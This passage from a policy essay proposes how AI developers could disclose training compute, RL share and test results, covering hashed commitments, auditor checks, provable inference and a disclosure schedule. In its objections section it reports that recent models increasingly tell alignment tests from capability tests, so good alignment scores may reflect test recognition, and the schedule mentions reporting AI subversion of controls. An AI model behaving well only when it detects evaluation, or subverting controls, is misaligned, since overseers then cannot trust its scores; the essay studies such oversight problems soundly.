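If the developer adds that the new model took 2.5 times as much compute as the old one, readers can calculate that RL compute grew by a factor of (2.5 × 1/3) / (1/10), or about 8.3. The old model's total was at most 10²⁶, so the ratio also narrows the new model's range by capping its total at 2.5 × 10²⁶. A developer that wants to reveal only a range has to check whether its other disclosures narrow it.

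From the compute range, a rival could estimate that the run cost $225 million to $675 million, at $225 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival would learn more from the RL share. If it had been using 5% of its training compute for RL, it would now know that a leading developer considered a third worthwhile. It still wouldn't know which tasks the developer used, how it graded them, or how many parameters and tokens went into pretraining. An attacker would learn nothing of practical use. If the developer is worried about rivals, it could publish the range immediately and the RL share a year later.

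### Checking a figure that stays secret

A company that publishes a *cryptographic hash* of a secret document can later prove that it hasn't changed the document. A hash is a short string calculated from the whole text. Changing a single digit in the text produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text from the string or write another text with the same hash. For example, if METR had published the hash of its unredacted Anthropic assessment on November 5, the British committee that asked for the assessment could confirm that any copy it received was the original.

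Hashing a single number needs more care. There are only 180 values with two significant figures between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so a rival could quickly hash them all and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the number before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it reveals the figure. If it hashes each figure separately, it can later reveal one without the rest.

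A hash doesn't prove that a figure is true. A company that left RL out of its compute total would still produce a valid hash of the wrong number. Publishing a hash also doesn't oblige the company to show anyone the document.

In an *auditor's attestation*, an auditor checks whether the figure is true by comparing it with the company's records, then publishes a signed statement that, for example, the total is within the stated range and includes RL. For compute, the auditor can estimate the total by multiplying parameters by tokens, estimate it again from chip-hours, and ask about any gap. These checks don't prove that the records are complete, because a company could have trained on rented chips that the auditor never heard about. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors can't fully exclude deception at the two levels of assurance now feasible. They also want each finding to lapse once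 its assumptions no longer hold, since a company may change a model within weeks of an audit.

The most technical approach is to prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches to each reply a proof that reveals nothing about the weights (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026). An evaluator who had tested a model in confidence could use these proofs to check that customers were getting the same model.

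*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Creating the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes, and one fingerprint covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 then produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds to prove. Anyone can check the proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

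Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which is too much for every reply. Spot checks on one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The checker would have to choose the replies after the provider had sent them, or the provider could use the cheaper model only when it didn't expect a check.

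These proofs start from the finished weights, so they don't show how the company trained the model or whether it is safe. The system is also a prototype. Its main security guarantees have machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all match.

### A disclosure schedule

The schedule below combines these methods. It is a judgment about what would be most useful with acceptable drawbacks, and it goes well beyond current law. "Governments" means regulators or legislative committees that can keep figures confidential.

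| Figure | Public | Evaluators | Governments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Range | Exact, with records | Exact | It determines which laws apply and helps rivals little |
| Parameters | None | Exact | Exact | They change few public judgments and expose running costs |
| Training tokens | Range with an upper end | Exact | Exact | Evaluators can use them to check the compute total |
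| Data cutoff | Date for each training stage | Same | Same | Readers can see which tests the model may have trained on |
| Filtering of hazardous data | Subjects covered | Rules and error rates | Rules, on request | The full rules could help someone evade the filter |
| RL share of compute | Rounded, after a year | Exact, immediately | Exact, immediately | It is valuable to rivals while it is new |
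| RL environments | Number and broad subjects | Full designs | Designs of hazardous ones, on request | Others could use the full designs |
| Pretraining loss | Released models, on a common test | All models | All models | A shared test allows fair comparisons |
| Test conditions and baselines | In full | Same, plus the questions | Same, plus hazardous questions if needed | Scores mean little without them |
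| Scores of unreleased models | Main conclusion | Exact, immediately | Exact, immediately | Governments need time to prepare, and exact scores may attract thieves |
| AI's effect on research speed | Central estimate and range | All the evidence | Evidence, on request | The estimate affects forecasts, while the details could help rivals |
| AI subversion of controls | Industry total | Every case | Serious cases, promptly | Case details may reveal weaknesses |

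For released models, the developer would publish its figures at launch. Waiting until launch is too late for a model already in use inside the company. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Deadlines for reports to evaluators and governments should be counted from that date, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

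The developer should fill in every public entry with a value, "not measured" or "withheld". For a withheld figure, it should also name the independent body that has seen it. This would close the gap in California's law for figures that a company simply omits. It would also replace unlabeled axes with explicit entries, since a compute axis without a scale would count as a withheld figure.

Withholding the parameter count from the public is the most debatable choice, because researchers want it and disclosing it carries little risk. But the compute range is already enough to compare a model with the legal thresholds, and a precise parameter count mostly helps competitors and customers work out the developer's costs. The case for withholding it would be weaker if a law or safety policy came to depend on model size.

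### Objections to the schedule

A published measure may become a target. A developer that wants to stay in a lower compute range could shift work into synthetic data, which the reported compute total may not count. Test scores have the same weakness. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in a November 2026 METR note, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model recognized the test. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. They would worry, for example, if a company let AI make more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work. Auditors should also be free to choose some measures themselves, so the company can't prepare for all of them.

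Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Suppose developer A tests its model for biological risk and publishes an alarming score, while developer B runs no test. If readers penalize A and ignore B, the rule gives developers a reason not to test. A better rule would require every large developer to run a minimum set of tests, so that "not measured" would be a violation for any test in that set. For research beyond the required tests, companies could share early or ambiguous findings confidentially with an evaluator before deciding what to publish.

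The cost of this schedule is a serious concern for small firms, but not for the developers it is meant for. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year of evaluators' time, plus the time of Anthropic's staff. Even if the assessment cost $1 million in total, that would be less than half a percent of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, though it would double the cost of a model that took $1 million to train. The full schedule should therefore apply only to the largest developers, and smaller ones could publish their test conditions, baselines and data cutoffs, which they already know. A compute threshold alone would miss a large company whose best models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule should also use revenue or total research compute.

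The last objection is that readers will compare numbers that don't measure the same thing. Developer A might report 10²⁶ FLOP for its final training run, while developer B reports 3 × 10²⁶ for everything, including experiments. If B's final run took a fifth of its total, that run used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than A's, even though B's reported number is three times as large. Withholding both numbers wouldn't prevent the mistake, because outsiders would compare their own rougher estimates instead. The regulator should define what each total includes, and developers should print the definition next to the figure. Where no common definition exists yet, as with Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses, a developer should compare a model's figure only with those of its own earlier models.
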